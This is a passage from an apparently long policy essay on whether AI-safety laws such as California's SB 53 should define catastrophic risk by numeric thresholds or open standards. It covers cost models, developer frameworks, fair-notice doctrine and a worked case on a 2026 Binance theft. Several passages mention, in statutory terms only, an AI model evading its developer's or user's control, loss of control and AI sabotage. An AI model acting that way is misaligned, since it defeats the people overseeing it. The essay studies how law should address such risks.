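| Original figures | $16 million | about 156 | Rule |
| Cases are ten times rarer (*p* = 0.0001) | $15.1 million | about 166 | Rule |
| Each case costs ten times more extra (*e* = $20 million) | $25 million | 100 | Rule |
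| Extra advice costs a tenth as much (*c* = $3,000) | $2.5 million | 1,000 | Standard |
| The rule costs four times more to make (*k* = $20 million) | $16 million | 625 | Standard |

Making cases ten times rarer would hardly matter, because enforcement accounts for only $1 million of the $16 million. Even if no case ever arose, the break-even point would rise only to about 167. The cost of advice matters far more. If developers took no advice, the standard would add only the $1 million for enforcement and would be cheaper. The rarity of disasters is therefore a good reason to choose a standard if nobody consults the law in advance, but a much weaker one if companies have to consult it before every release.

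Precedent would reduce the standard's cost, but not by enough to change the result. With these figures, the chance that any of the 500 consultations will lead to a case is only about 39 percent. Even if the first judgment completely settled the definition's meaning, the standard would still add about $12.6 million on average, because developers would probably hold most of the consultations without a judgment to guide them.

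The $30,000 saving is the weakest figure in the example. It is how much less advice costs under a rule than under a standard, so it is large only if the rule settles the question developers need advice on. California's 50-person threshold mainly helps developers rule out small risks, and they still have to work out what "material" means for large ones. If the threshold saved $30,000 in one consultation out of ten and nothing in the other nine, the average saving would be $3,000, and at a promulgation cost of $5 million the standard would be cheaper. Reusing old advice could also lower the average saving.

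A rule saves the most when the same question keeps coming back. AI models change quickly, which may make old advice go out of date and keep *c* high, but that doesn't clearly favor a rule. If new models keep raising questions that last year's lawyers didn't foresee, the legislature probably didn't foresee them either, and developers would need new advice under the rule too.

### Testing the assumptions

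One of the model's main assumptions is that the cases are similar enough for a single rule to cover them all. Suppose the 500 consultations fell into 50 kinds of risk, each of which came up ten times and needed its own $5 million rule. The rules would cost $250 million, while the standard would still cost $16 million. Kaplow accepts that standards do best when behavior varies so much that any particular scenario is rare. He gives the example of negligence, a field with many disputes, some of which involve circumstances that may never recur.

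In SB 53, "more than 50 people" means the same thing for a pathogen, a cyberattack and a model that escapes its developer's control, so lawmakers can set the number once for everyone to use. The meaning of "expert-level assistance" in the same law may have to be worked out separately for biological and nuclear weapons, and again as models improve. The cost argument therefore supports a rule for the number of casualties more strongly than for the rest of the definition.

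The formula also assumes that a rule and a standard end up with the same content and differ only in who decides that content and when. In AI law, the legislature and the court could easily reach different answers. A court that interprets a severity definition in 2031 may know things about AI that no legislature knew in 2025, and the formula leaves out this advantage of a standard. But a court that first sees the definition after a disaster may find it hard to believe that the risk ever looked immaterial.

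This assumption also affects how to interpret *k*. The $5 million in the example pays for the studies, hearings and negotiation needed to find out whether 50 is a good number. A legislature could guess and write "50" into a bill for almost nothing, but it could then no longer assume that the rule has the content a well-informed court would have chosen. Any harm from a badly chosen threshold should be counted against the rule, and could be far larger than any of the legal costs.

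Another assumption is that actors are liable for all the harm they cause. Kaplow explains that if they are, and if courts make no predictable errors, a company's own decision about whether to buy advice is also the right one for society. The state AI laws impose far less than full liability. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and victims have no right to sue under it. The $3 million maximum is 0.3 percent of the $1 billion in property damage at which a risk becomes catastrophic. Victims might still sue under ordinary accident law, and a company would worry about its reputation, but the statute alone gives it only a modest reason to find out exactly what the definition means.

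Suppose a company sees a 5 percent chance of a $1 million penalty if it misreads the law. Avoiding that risk is worth $50,000 to the company, so it might pay $20,000 for advice about a rule but refuse to pay $50,000 or more for advice about a standard, even if a mistake could cost the public hundreds of millions of dollars. With a larger penalty, it might have bought advice in either case. Forgoing advice about the standard saves the company money but makes it more likely to overlook a serious risk. The formula *nc* + *npe* can therefore understate the case for a rule when penalties are weak.

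Raising the penalties would help only up to a point, because the model applies only to developers who can pay for the harm they cause. At $10 million per death, an event that killed 100,000 people would do $1 trillion of damage. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue could pay only a tiny part of that, and it would lose no more in a disaster a hundred times larger than one that already bankrupts it. It will therefore spend too little on advice and precautions under either a rule or a standard. This is one reason for lawmakers to require safety plans in advance instead of relying on lawsuits afterwards. Penalties for inadequate plans may also influence a company's behavior more than the prospect of liability for a catastrophe, because the company can afford to pay them.

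The model also fits some uses of a severity definition better than others. Kaplow notes that the analysis changes when a decision concerns future conduct, as with a license or an injunction, because the authorities then decide before anyone acts, whether the law is a rule or a standard. A power to block an AI model's release works this way. The company would learn the official answer before release, so it would have less need to predict it, though it might still want to know before spending heavily on training. Officials would have to repeat the same inquiry for each AI model if the law gave them only a standard. A rule's savings in enforcement therefore matter more for blocking powers, while its savings in legal advice matter more for planning and reporting duties.

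### Could a legislature do the sum?

Posner doubts that legislatures could use the model even if its assumptions held. They would need to know the costs of making a rule, getting legal advice and holding court proceedings, and how likely accidents are when people know the law and when they don't. Hearings thorough enough to supply all these figures would also reveal the best rule, and the legislature might as well enact it. If the hearings were narrower, the legislature would first have to decide whether they were worth their cost, a decision that also takes information, and so on without end.

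The usual reply is that a model can be useful for identifying the right quantities even if nobody can measure them exactly. Posner accepts it in many areas of law but finds it less convincing for a theory about how lawmakers should save their own effort. He asks why lawmakers who know enough to estimate the inputs don't know enough to write the rule.

The objection seems too strong for severity definitions. A legislature could learn roughly what companies spend on legal advice without learning how many deaths should count as catastrophic, since different people know the answers to those two questions. Several frontier developers have to comply with both California's definition and the EU's, so lawmakers could ask them what each one costs to interpret. Their answers would be imprecise and perhaps self-serving, but even a rough survey might distinguish an extra advice cost of $30,000 from one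 of $3,000. That difference is enough to change whether a rule or a standard is cheaper in the example.

Even a careful survey might not influence the lawmakers who commissioned it. They bear the cost of drafting a rule, while companies bear most of the cost of interpreting a standard. Kaplow cites Diver for the possibility that regulators care more about their own costs than about private ones, which would make standards more common than they should be. Posner suggests that legislators may also have a reason to prefer rules. Voters can't easily judge the quality of a law, so legislators may put visible effort into detailed rules to show that they are diligent, and leave controversial subjects to the courts. The state AI laws fit this only in part, since they deal with a controversial subject but still contain numbers.

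### Why New York and Illinois used California's numbers

A state that copies another's rule can skip most of the work of writing its own, which lowers *k* in the model. If California spent $5 million on its definition and Illinois could adopt it for $200,000, Illinois would break even after seven consultations at the invented figure of $32,000 each. A rule barely worth writing for one state could therefore be well worth copying for the next. Copying a standard saves much less, because writing a standard takes less work in the first place. A state that borrowed the words "systemic risk" from the EU would get little guidance from them unless it also followed the European Commission's guidelines and the decisions of European courts.

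This could explain why New York and Illinois adopted California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it doesn't fit New York's history very well. The New York legislature passed its first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53, and that version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. New York had already drafted its own definition when it switched to California's, so a wish to save drafting costs can't explain the switch.

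The states also had political reasons to agree with one another. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that the Illinois law furthers a state-led push for a national framework in place of federal regulation. Governor JB Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. One definition shared by three states comes closer to a national rule than three different definitions would, whether or not 50 is the best number. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the states appear to have harmonized their shared obligations intentionally.

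Posner would not find this unusual. He argues that legislatures mostly imitate earlier laws, some of them foreign, and seldom weigh costs in the way the model describes. He thinks that counting imitation as a sensible way to save on promulgation costs would make the theory trivial, because almost any choice would then be evidence for it. He allows that imitation might produce good laws in the long run. If legislatures revise rules that visibly fail and keep those that work, the rules available for copying will tend to improve, though perhaps slowly. For catastrophic risks, this process could be very slow, since a badly chosen threshold might not visibly fail until a disaster occurs.

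Harmonization does save money in one way that fits the model. A company that operates in all three states can analyze once whether an AI model poses a catastrophic risk, whereas separate thresholds would require three analyses. New York's switch from 100 people to 50 may therefore have saved developers more in legal advice than it saved the state in drafting. The saving will last only as long as the three states interpret the open-ended words alike, and a California judgment on the meaning of "material" would not bind a court in New York or Illinois.

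## Which style tells developers in advance what they must do?

The usual argument for numeric thresholds is that they let companies plan. It assumes that developers plan around the law, that they plan better when they can predict how officials and courts will apply it, and that a number makes this easier to predict than a word like "significant" does. If all three assumptions are true, a company that trains a model under California's definition should know more about its duties in advance than one that trains the same model under the EU's.

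Large AI companies plan around the law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic explained on December 19, 2025, how it would comply with SB 53, which took effect just under two weeks later.

Companies also seem to value predictability for its own sake. *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* observes that large, well-advised corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards, and accept less favorable rules as long as they are clear. When the law becomes less certain, a company that has already chosen its best level of compliance gains very little by adjusting it slightly, but the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove harms it directly. This shows only that companies benefit from clarity. The public also benefits if the clear law produces conduct worth having.

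The third premise is the weakest, because how easily a company can predict a number depends on what the number measures.

### A speed limit and a death toll

Drivers control their speed and can read it off the speedometer, so they can obey a 55-mph limit without predicting anything. Suppose the law instead fined anyone whose trip carried more than a 1-in-a-million chance of killing somebody. This limit is just as exact, but drivers would have to estimate how the weather, their tires and everyone else's driving affected the odds, and two careful drivers could reach very different answers.

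California's 50-person threshold is more like the second law. A developer controls how it trains a model, which tests it runs, who gets access and how well it guards the weights, but not how skilled an attacker will be or how quickly hospitals will respond.

Experience is a poor guide to the small probabilities that a developer has to forecast. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that its rate is below about 3/*n*. The industry would therefore need about 30,000 releases without a catastrophe to show that the chance of one is below 1 in 10,000 per release. Fifty releases without a catastrophe would still be consistent with a chance of almost 6 percent per release. Developers have to build their estimates from assumptions, expert opinion and experiments on parts of the problem instead.

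Other duties in the same statute resemble the speed limit. A company knows whether it has published a safety framework, and whether 15 days have passed since it discovered an incident. A legislature could write more rules of this kind, for example by requiring a particular test before every release. Such rules would be easy to follow, but they would make people safer only if the legislature had chosen the right requirements.

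An exact threshold can affect behavior in the same way as a vague one if it applies to an uncertain outcome. Calfee and Craswell (1985) make this point in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, discussing a case from Peter Diamond's earlier work in which the legal standard is certain but the defendant only partly controls the outcome it applies to. A little more care then lowers the chance of liability without removing it, just as it does when the defendant can't tell where a court will set the standard.

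### Too much care or too little

Calfee and Craswell show that vague laws can make people careless as well as overcautious, although lawyers often expect only overcaution. Later writers usually cite the published article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee 1986), but the working paper sets out the mathematics in full.

Suppose an AI accident would do $1 billion of damage, and a developer that takes no special precautions has a 1 percent chance of causing one. The expected harm is $10 million. Spending $3 million on precautions halves the chance, and spending another $3 million halves it again. The first $3 million is worth spending because it prevents $5 million of expected harm, but the second is not because it prevents only $2.5 million.

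If the law clearly required the first precaution and made companies that skipped it pay for all the harm they caused, the developer would do exactly what the law required. Suppose instead that the law required only "reasonable" precautions. In one version of the example, the chance that courts would hold the developer liable for an accident is 99 percent if it spent nothing, 80 percent if it spent $3 million and 5 percent if it spent $6 million. In the other version, spending makes little difference, and the chances are 30, 25 and 20 percent.

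| Spending on precautions | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost if care greatly affects liability | Developer's expected cost if care hardly affects liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $9.9 million | **$3 million** |
| $3 million | $5 million | **$8 million** | $7 million | $4.25 million |
| $6 million | $2.5 million | $8.5 million | **$6.1 million** | $6.5 million |

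Bold marks the lowest figure in each of the last three columns. Society does best if the developer spends $3 million on care. The developer spends too much in the first version, because extra care is a cheap way to escape liability for the whole accident. It spends nothing in the second, because it will probably escape liability anyway.

The general condition weighs these two effects against each other. Let *x* be the risk that a company runs, *L*(*x*) the expected harm and *F*(*x*) the probability that a court will apply a standard stricter than *x*, so that the company has to pay. *L*′ and *F*′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with *x*. At the level of risk that is best for society, *x*\*, the company has an incentive to take too much care if

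*F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*) > [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*)

The left-hand side is what the company gains by lowering its chance of having to pay. The right-hand side is the part of the harm from extra risk that the company ignores because it may never have to pay. If the right-hand side is larger, the company takes too little care.

This can happen even if courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. Calfee and Craswell find that defendants facing such courts may still take too much or too little care. Too little care is most likely when the best level of risk is almost zero, which is plausibly true of AI catastrophes. In the version where every accident does the same damage, whether defendants take too little care depends on how the best level of risk compares with the range of standards a court might apply, not on the size of the damage. If the right risk were 1 in 100,000 but a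 company thought that courts might accept anything up to 1 in 1,000, it would have little legal reason to aim for the stricter figure, however many people were in danger.

The effect of uncertainty also depends on the type of penalty. If violators pay only for the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused, uncertainty always leads to too little care. If they pay a fixed fine, the right fine is *L*′(*x*\*)/*F*′(*x*\*), the extra harm divided by the extra chance of punishment. In the example, the first $3 million of precautions prevents $5 million of expected harm. If it also lowered the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points, the fine would have to be about $50 million to reflect the harm. Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, those precautions would save the developer only $100,000 in expected fines. The comparison is rough, because the act penalizes failures to publish,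 report or follow a framework rather than risk itself, and accident victims may be able to sue under other laws. But it suggests that a vague severity definition backed by small fines is more likely to produce too little care than too much.

Calfee and Craswell assume that companies care only about average gains and losses. A company that dislikes risk will take more care than their basic model predicts. Korobkin accepts that risk aversion pushes people to stay well on the legal side of a vague line, but describes a bias that pushes them the other way. In one set of experiments, people who played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit thought that the same facts favored their own side. A team that has spent a year building an AI model may similarly find it easy to believe that the model's risks aren't "material".

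Judges are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event looked beforehand after learning that it happened. According to Korobkin, this bias makes courts too harsh when they ask whether someone acted reasonably, and even experienced decision-makers have trouble avoiding it. A developer that expects harsh judgments may take extra care, but one that trusts its own optimistic reading of the law may not.

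Korobkin suggests tying a standard to customary practice, which is easier to predict and less subject to hindsight bias. If "material" came to mean whatever frontier developers normally treat as material, a company could learn much about its duties by reading its competitors' safety frameworks. The drawback is that a few companies would set the standard for their own industry.

*Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance* (Boussalis, Feldman and Smith, 2017) compared how people edited a document under detailed and vague instructions. The instructions also varied in whether they mentioned monitoring and whether they appealed to good faith. The researchers expected detailed instructions to improve compliance but harm performance and trust when people were monitored, and to work better alongside an appeal to good faith. They found that people edited better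 with detailed instructions than with vague ones when they needed guidance for the task.

The experiment supports precise rules about what developers must do, such as rules on tests and security, more than it supports a casualty threshold. An editor can see whether a sentence follows the instructions, but a developer can't tell from looking at a model whether it will contribute to 51 deaths.

### Waiting to see what companies do

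Unpredictability can help if it lets a regulator learn before deciding. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, analyze a regulator that knows how much a precaution would benefit the public but not what it would cost each company. Their main example is bank capital requirements, though the model applies to any required level of care. Under a standard, companies act before the regulator settles the requirement, so the regulator can infer something about their costs from what they do.

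Suppose a security measure for AI models is worth $100 million to the public. It costs some developers $60 million and others $150 million, and only the developers know which group they are in. Requiring it from a low-cost developer produces a net gain of $40 million, while requiring it from a high-cost one produces a net loss of $50 million. A regulator that has to choose in advance should require the measure only if it thinks there is more than about a 56 percent chance that a developer has low costs. If it misjudges that chance, the rule will still be predictable, but it will be wasteful or too lax.

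A standard could avoid that error, but a large company can exploit it. Suppose that adding the same measure after training would cost a low-cost developer $120 million instead of $60 million. The developer could skip it at first, knowing that it will cost more than the $100 million it is worth by the time the regulator decides. A regulator that wants to maximize net benefits would then not require the measure. Kotowski and colleagues call this a credibility problem, and note that a rule avoids it because the regulator commits itself before the company acts.

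The danger is greatest when one company is large relative to the market. With many small companies, no single one can influence the requirement much, and the regulator can learn a lot from their combined behavior. Frontier AI is closer to the first case. Kotowski and colleagues find that standards do relatively well when compliance costs are uncertain and late adjustments are cheap. An AI developer might be able to add an output filter to a finished model cheaply, but retraining the model would be expensive, and improving security later cannot recover stolen weights.

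Their model assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out the cost of gathering information, which is central to Kaplow's analysis. It also concerns how much care the law requires, whereas a severity definition determines which risks require care. The model applies most directly to the open-ended words in these laws, such as "material" and "significant". If regulators wait to see how the leading developers interpret these words before taking a position, those developers have a reason to start with a lenient interpretation.

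### What developers do with the definition

Since companies can't measure future deaths, they test what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and describes capability thresholds as points at which particular abilities would pose severe risk and require new mitigations. The frameworks that companies have written for the new laws take the same approach.

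OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the state laws' numbers almost exactly. Its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion of property damage or losses in a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 30 people and seriously injured 40 would exceed its threshold but not OpenAI's. The difference may not matter in practice, because OpenAI's definition covers risks of "severe harm" more generally and gives the figures only as an example.

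The figures then drop out of the process. For biological weapons, the framework gets from the definition to a decision about a model in several steps:

1. OpenAI identifies chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as one of four categories of systemic risk.
2. It divides the models' abilities into three tiers. A model reaches the second if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the third if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention.
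3. Before deployment, OpenAI runs tests that approximate these abilities, and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier.
4. It then considers other evidence, such as experts' attempts to misuse the model, and makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

None of the tiers includes a number of deaths. An engineer who wants to know whether a model needs stronger safeguards will look at the tiers and the test scores, but a high score doesn't settle the question. OpenAI says some tests can rule out that a model has reached a new tier but can't establish that it has. It has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule this out. A company that works this way has replaced the forecast of 50 deaths with something it can partly measure, but its final decision still resembles applying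 a standard.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic also grade capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated on April 17, aims to address "severe risks" from models' "high-impact capabilities", a phrase that also appears in the EU AI Act. It is built around Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose such risks without further mitigation. The April version adds Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, according to an updated post (Google DeepMind, 2025). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, calls it an improvement but objects that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

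Anthropic says that its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for SB 53 and other legal requirements, uses a tiered system to evaluate models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. It keeps a separate voluntary policy for practices that go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI also keeps a separate voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework. When it published its governance framework on May 28, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It warns in the governance framework that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

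The weak point is the link between the capability and the harm. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five developers' voluntary frameworks with international risk management standards. It finds that the frameworks often don't explain why a company chose a particular threshold, or how test results translate into the severity and likelihood of harm. A developer could follow its own thresholds without knowing whether they correspond to a material risk of 50 deaths.

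The EU's Code of Practice also leaves much of the job of defining severity precisely to companies. As summarized in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), it commits signatories to setting "clear and measurable thresholds" of acceptable risk for each systemic risk they identify.

OpenAI uses one framework for both California and the EU, and applies the term "systemic risk" to what both laws cover. Its tiers are the same for both, which suggests that California's 50-person threshold doesn't give developers much more guidance than the EU's wording. The breadth of the definitions seems to matter more. OpenAI has no settled tiers for its fourth category, harmful manipulation, and describes its approach to it as exploratory. That category includes election interference, which is mainly a concern of the EU's definition. This is one company's practice, and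 a firm that has to satisfy both laws has good reason to build a single system. A developer that operated only in California might rely more on the numbers.

### Planning to stay just below the line

A clear line also lets people see how much they can get away with. Korobkin imagines a town that bans noise above 100 decibels at night. An inconsiderate neighbor can play music at 99 decibels next to a sleeper's window, even if it would be easy to close the window or wear headphones. A ban on unreasonable noise would prohibit this. The numerical limit may also change how considerate people behave, because they may come to think 99 decibels is neighborly.

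A person can keep a stereo just under a noise limit because it has a volume control. A developer has similar control over how much computing power it uses, so it could stop training just short of the scope threshold. It can't adjust a model to cause at most 50 deaths. If the model helps someone release a pathogen, the toll could be zero or 50,000, so no sensible company would try to land just below the limit. A threshold based on an uncertain outcome is therefore harder to game in this way than one based on conduct.

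Companies can instead adjust their forecasts. Suppose a risk team assumes that an attack would reach 400 people and kill or seriously injure 12 percent of them. The forecast is 48 casualties, which is below the threshold. At 13 percent, it would be 52, which is above it. If the evidence is consistent with both percentages, the team can choose the lower one without lying, and an outsider would find it hard to prove that the company chose it to stay below the threshold.

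This matters only when the harm would be close to the numerical threshold, though. For a much larger attack, the company would have to argue that the risk wasn't material, and the threshold wouldn't prevent wishful thinking about the risk.

Companies may also influence where the line is drawn. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examined the first version of Anthropic's voluntary policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh objects that such figures lack a rigorous justification, and that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its system in a lower risk class. Developers cannot raise a casualty figure set by statute, such as the 50 in California's SB 53. But SB 53 lets developers set their own capability thresholds, which determine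 the safeguards a model gets, so the thresholds that are most useful for planning are also the easiest for companies to change.

Kasirzadeh points out another gap in definitions that apply to one model at a time. An attacker could combine several models, each below the threshold, to cause a catastrophe that none of them would have made possible alone. Each developer could then forecast honestly and still miss the danger.

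### Fair notice

US courts derive a doctrine of fair notice from the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Under this doctrine, a law that punishes people is invalid if ordinary people have to guess at what it requires. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for public contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Contractors couldn't tell which of several going rates was the current one, or how far the locality extended.

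Businesses that face civil penalties get less protection against vague laws. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court upheld a local ordinance that required a license to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. It reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and can often ask officials what it means. It also reasoned that the consequences of a mistake are less severe when the penalties are civil. Both points apply to large AI developers under SB 53. A court would therefore be unlikely to strike down that law's definition of catastrophic risk just because "material" is vague, and a civil law that used a phrase like "significant effect on public safety" might well survive too.

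*Johnson v. United States* (2015) gives developers a better argument. Congress had lengthened the sentences of repeat offenders whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and then decide whether its risk was serious enough, and the Supreme Court held that this left too much to guesswork. A developer could make the same objection to having to imagine a future attacker and decide whether the risk is material. But the Court also said it didn't doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a test such as "substantial risk" to what someone has actually done. California could reply that its definition concerns a real model, for which the company has test results and a written risk assessment.

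The state's position would be strongest if a company had broken a promise in its own framework, because the company wrote the promise and knew what it meant. It would be weaker if the attorney general sought a penalty because the framework omitted a risk that the company had honestly considered immaterial. The precise threshold of 50 people wouldn't help the state much in that dispute, because the company could accept that hundreds of people might die and still argue that nobody had told it how likely those deaths had to be for the risk to count as material.

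Officials can reduce this problem by explaining what an open term means before they enforce it. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside about $1.24 million in fines on ABC and its affiliated stations for broadcasting a few seconds of nudity. The Federal Communications Commission had announced its stricter policy only after the broadcast, so the stations lacked fair notice. If a regulator announced how likely 50 deaths must be for the risk to count as material, and applied that figure only to later conduct, developers would have better notice than the statute gives them.

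## What does it cost to decide whether a harm was severe enough?

In Kaplow's model, each case costs more to enforce under a standard than under a rule, because the court has to work out what the law requires as well as what happened. After a large AI accident, finding out what happened could be the more expensive of the two, and a numeric threshold makes only part of that investigation cheaper.

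### Before a harm and after one

Before a harm occurs, most of the evidence is in the developer's own files. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the text in AGORA exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A court could therefore settle a dispute over such a statement by deciding whether it was reasonable, without deciding whether the risk was really catastrophic. Developers must also keep for five years whatever they redact from the documents they publish, so the evidence should still exist when the state asks for it.

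After a harm, a court no longer has to rely on a forecast, but the evidence may be split among the victims, the attackers and several companies. SB 53's reporting duty requires someone to decide at this stage whether the harm resulted from a catastrophic risk. The table below compares what a court would have to establish under California's definition and under a qualitative one, such as the EU's "systemic risk".

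| Question | Numeric definition (California) | Qualitative definition (EU) |
|---|---|---|
| How many people did it hurt, and how badly? | Whether deaths and "serious" injuries add up to more than 50 | Roughly how many, and whether the effect on health or safety was significant |
| How much property did it destroy? | Whether damage and losses exceed $1 billion | Roughly how much, and whether the effect on the Union market was significant |
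| Was it one event? | Whether all the harm came from a "single incident" | Whether the harm could spread at scale across the value chain |
| What did the AI do? | Whether a frontier model materially contributed, and behaved in one of three listed ways | Whether the harm came from the high-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model |

Under both definitions, somebody has to find out who was hurt, what was lost and how the AI model contributed. Numerical thresholds replace only the judgment of whether the harm was large enough. They save the most effort in cases such as an accident with 20 deaths. That is clearly below a threshold of 50, but lawyers could spend months arguing over whether it is significant.

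A numerical threshold can make a case more expensive when the harm is close to it. Suppose an AI model attacks a hospital network, 47 patients die, and six others suffer injuries, but doctors disagree about how serious those injuries are. The harm exceeds a threshold of 50 deaths and serious injuries only if at least four of the six injuries are serious. Each side would pay medical experts to argue about individual patients, including whether some of the 47 would have died anyway. A court applying a standard could find that 47 deaths are significant and ignore the six injuries. If the attack had killed 3,000 people, no court would need to examine the six injuries under either definition.

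California's definition has another advantage that comes from its checklist form rather than its numbers. A court can start with the condition that is cheapest to check and stop as soon as one fails. Suppose it costs $20,000 to find out whether a frontier model was involved and $2 million to trace what the model did. If half of all cases fail the first test, stopping there cuts the average cost from $2.02 million to $1.02 million. A court applying the EU's definition could also stop early if no general-purpose model was involved, but otherwise it would have to weigh probability, severity and reach together. California's saving applies only to cases that fail, because a court has to go through the whole list to find that a harm qualifies.

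### The theft from Binance

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's own AI tools played a part. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI held North Korea responsible. North Korea denied it. Applying California's definition to the theft shows where the effort of deciding severity would go. This is an exercise, not a legal finding, and most of the known facts come from Binance's own early investigation.

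Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence of events from Binance's report:

1. In June, an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
2. In September, a fake recruiter persuaded another engineer to download a coding test that contained malware.
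3. On October 20, the hackers used that engineer's computer, together with an internal AI tool, to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes transfers from Binance's wallets.

The easy part is deciding whether the Binance theft met the $1 billion threshold. Greig (2026) reports in *Binance CEO says 'months-long campaign' led to $6.3 billion theft* that $6.34 billion was stolen and that Binance and other platforms froze about $2.85 billion. Even if Binance recovered everything that was frozen, it would still have lost about $3.5 billion. Binance replaced 98 percent of the affected assets from its own funds, according to AFP's *Binance reveals hackers used fake job interviews, malicious code in $6-bn heist* (2026), but this only moved the loss from its customers to the company.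 The bitcoin alone was worth $1.4 billion, so its theft would meet the threshold even if a court treated the theft of each currency as a separate incident. A court applying only the word "significant" would reach the same answer almost as fast.

The next question is whether a frontier model was involved. Neither Constantin nor Greig names the model behind the internal AI tool. If its training took fewer than 10^26 operations, the theft falls outside the definition, whatever the tool did. Once someone had identified the model, its developer could easily check the figure in its records.

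Deciding whether the model materially contributed would be much harder. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, points out in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the rest of the attack used familiar methods, such as a fake recruiter and reused credentials, and that "none of it required a model." The model's developer could argue that the thieves already controlled a computer inside the company and would have reached the other two machines anyway. The attorney general could reply that the thieves actually used the AI tool to get there, and that they could not have started the transfers without credentials from the employees they had compromised.

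Which of them is right depends on what the tool did on October 20. It might have found a route the hackers had missed into the two machines, or it might have saved them an hour of searching through internal documents. The evidence may no longer exist. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers used a self-destruct mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*).

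AI may also have helped in ways that nobody has confirmed. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people. The fake recruiters shared a social media account with personal photos and videos. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, suggests that AI might have generated them but finds Binance's report unclear on this. Press accounts of the report also differ about the interviews. Constantin describes a video call with the supposed chief executive of the fake company, while Landymore writes that the follow-up interview took place over text. A court would need to know which is true before it could ask whether AI had generated the face on a video call. If it had, the model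 might come from a different developer than Binance's tool did.

Even if a frontier model made the theft possible, the theft would probably not meet California's definition. A theft counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the hackers were presumably telling the tool what to do. SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight counts. If a thief's supervision is enough, the definition excludes any theft in which criminals closely direct an AI model, however much they steal. If only the lawful user's supervision counts, the theft might qualify because Binance failed to notice the misuse.

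The attorney general could instead argue that the model evaded its user's control, which is another of the listed kinds of conduct. Binance did lose control of its tool, but hackers took that control, and the definition requires the model itself to evade it.

The FBI, the Secret Service and private blockchain analysts were trying to find out who had taken the money and where it was going, which they could do without knowing how much computing power had gone into the AI model. Elliptic thought the laundering was probably automated with human oversight, and not the work of an AI agent, but even that opinion concerns what happened after the theft. Anyone who wanted to apply SB 53 would have to pay for a further investigation, in which the amount stolen would hardly matter.

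It isn't clear who would start that investigation. SB 53 requires the developer of the frontier model, not the company that used it, to report. The developer might never learn that a customer's internal tool ran on its model.

### Three Mile Island

Since 1968, American nuclear law has used numbers to identify severe accidents. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs compensation for nuclear accidents, lets victims of an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence" recover money without proving that the plant's operator was negligent, and the operator can't argue that the victims contributed to their own injuries.

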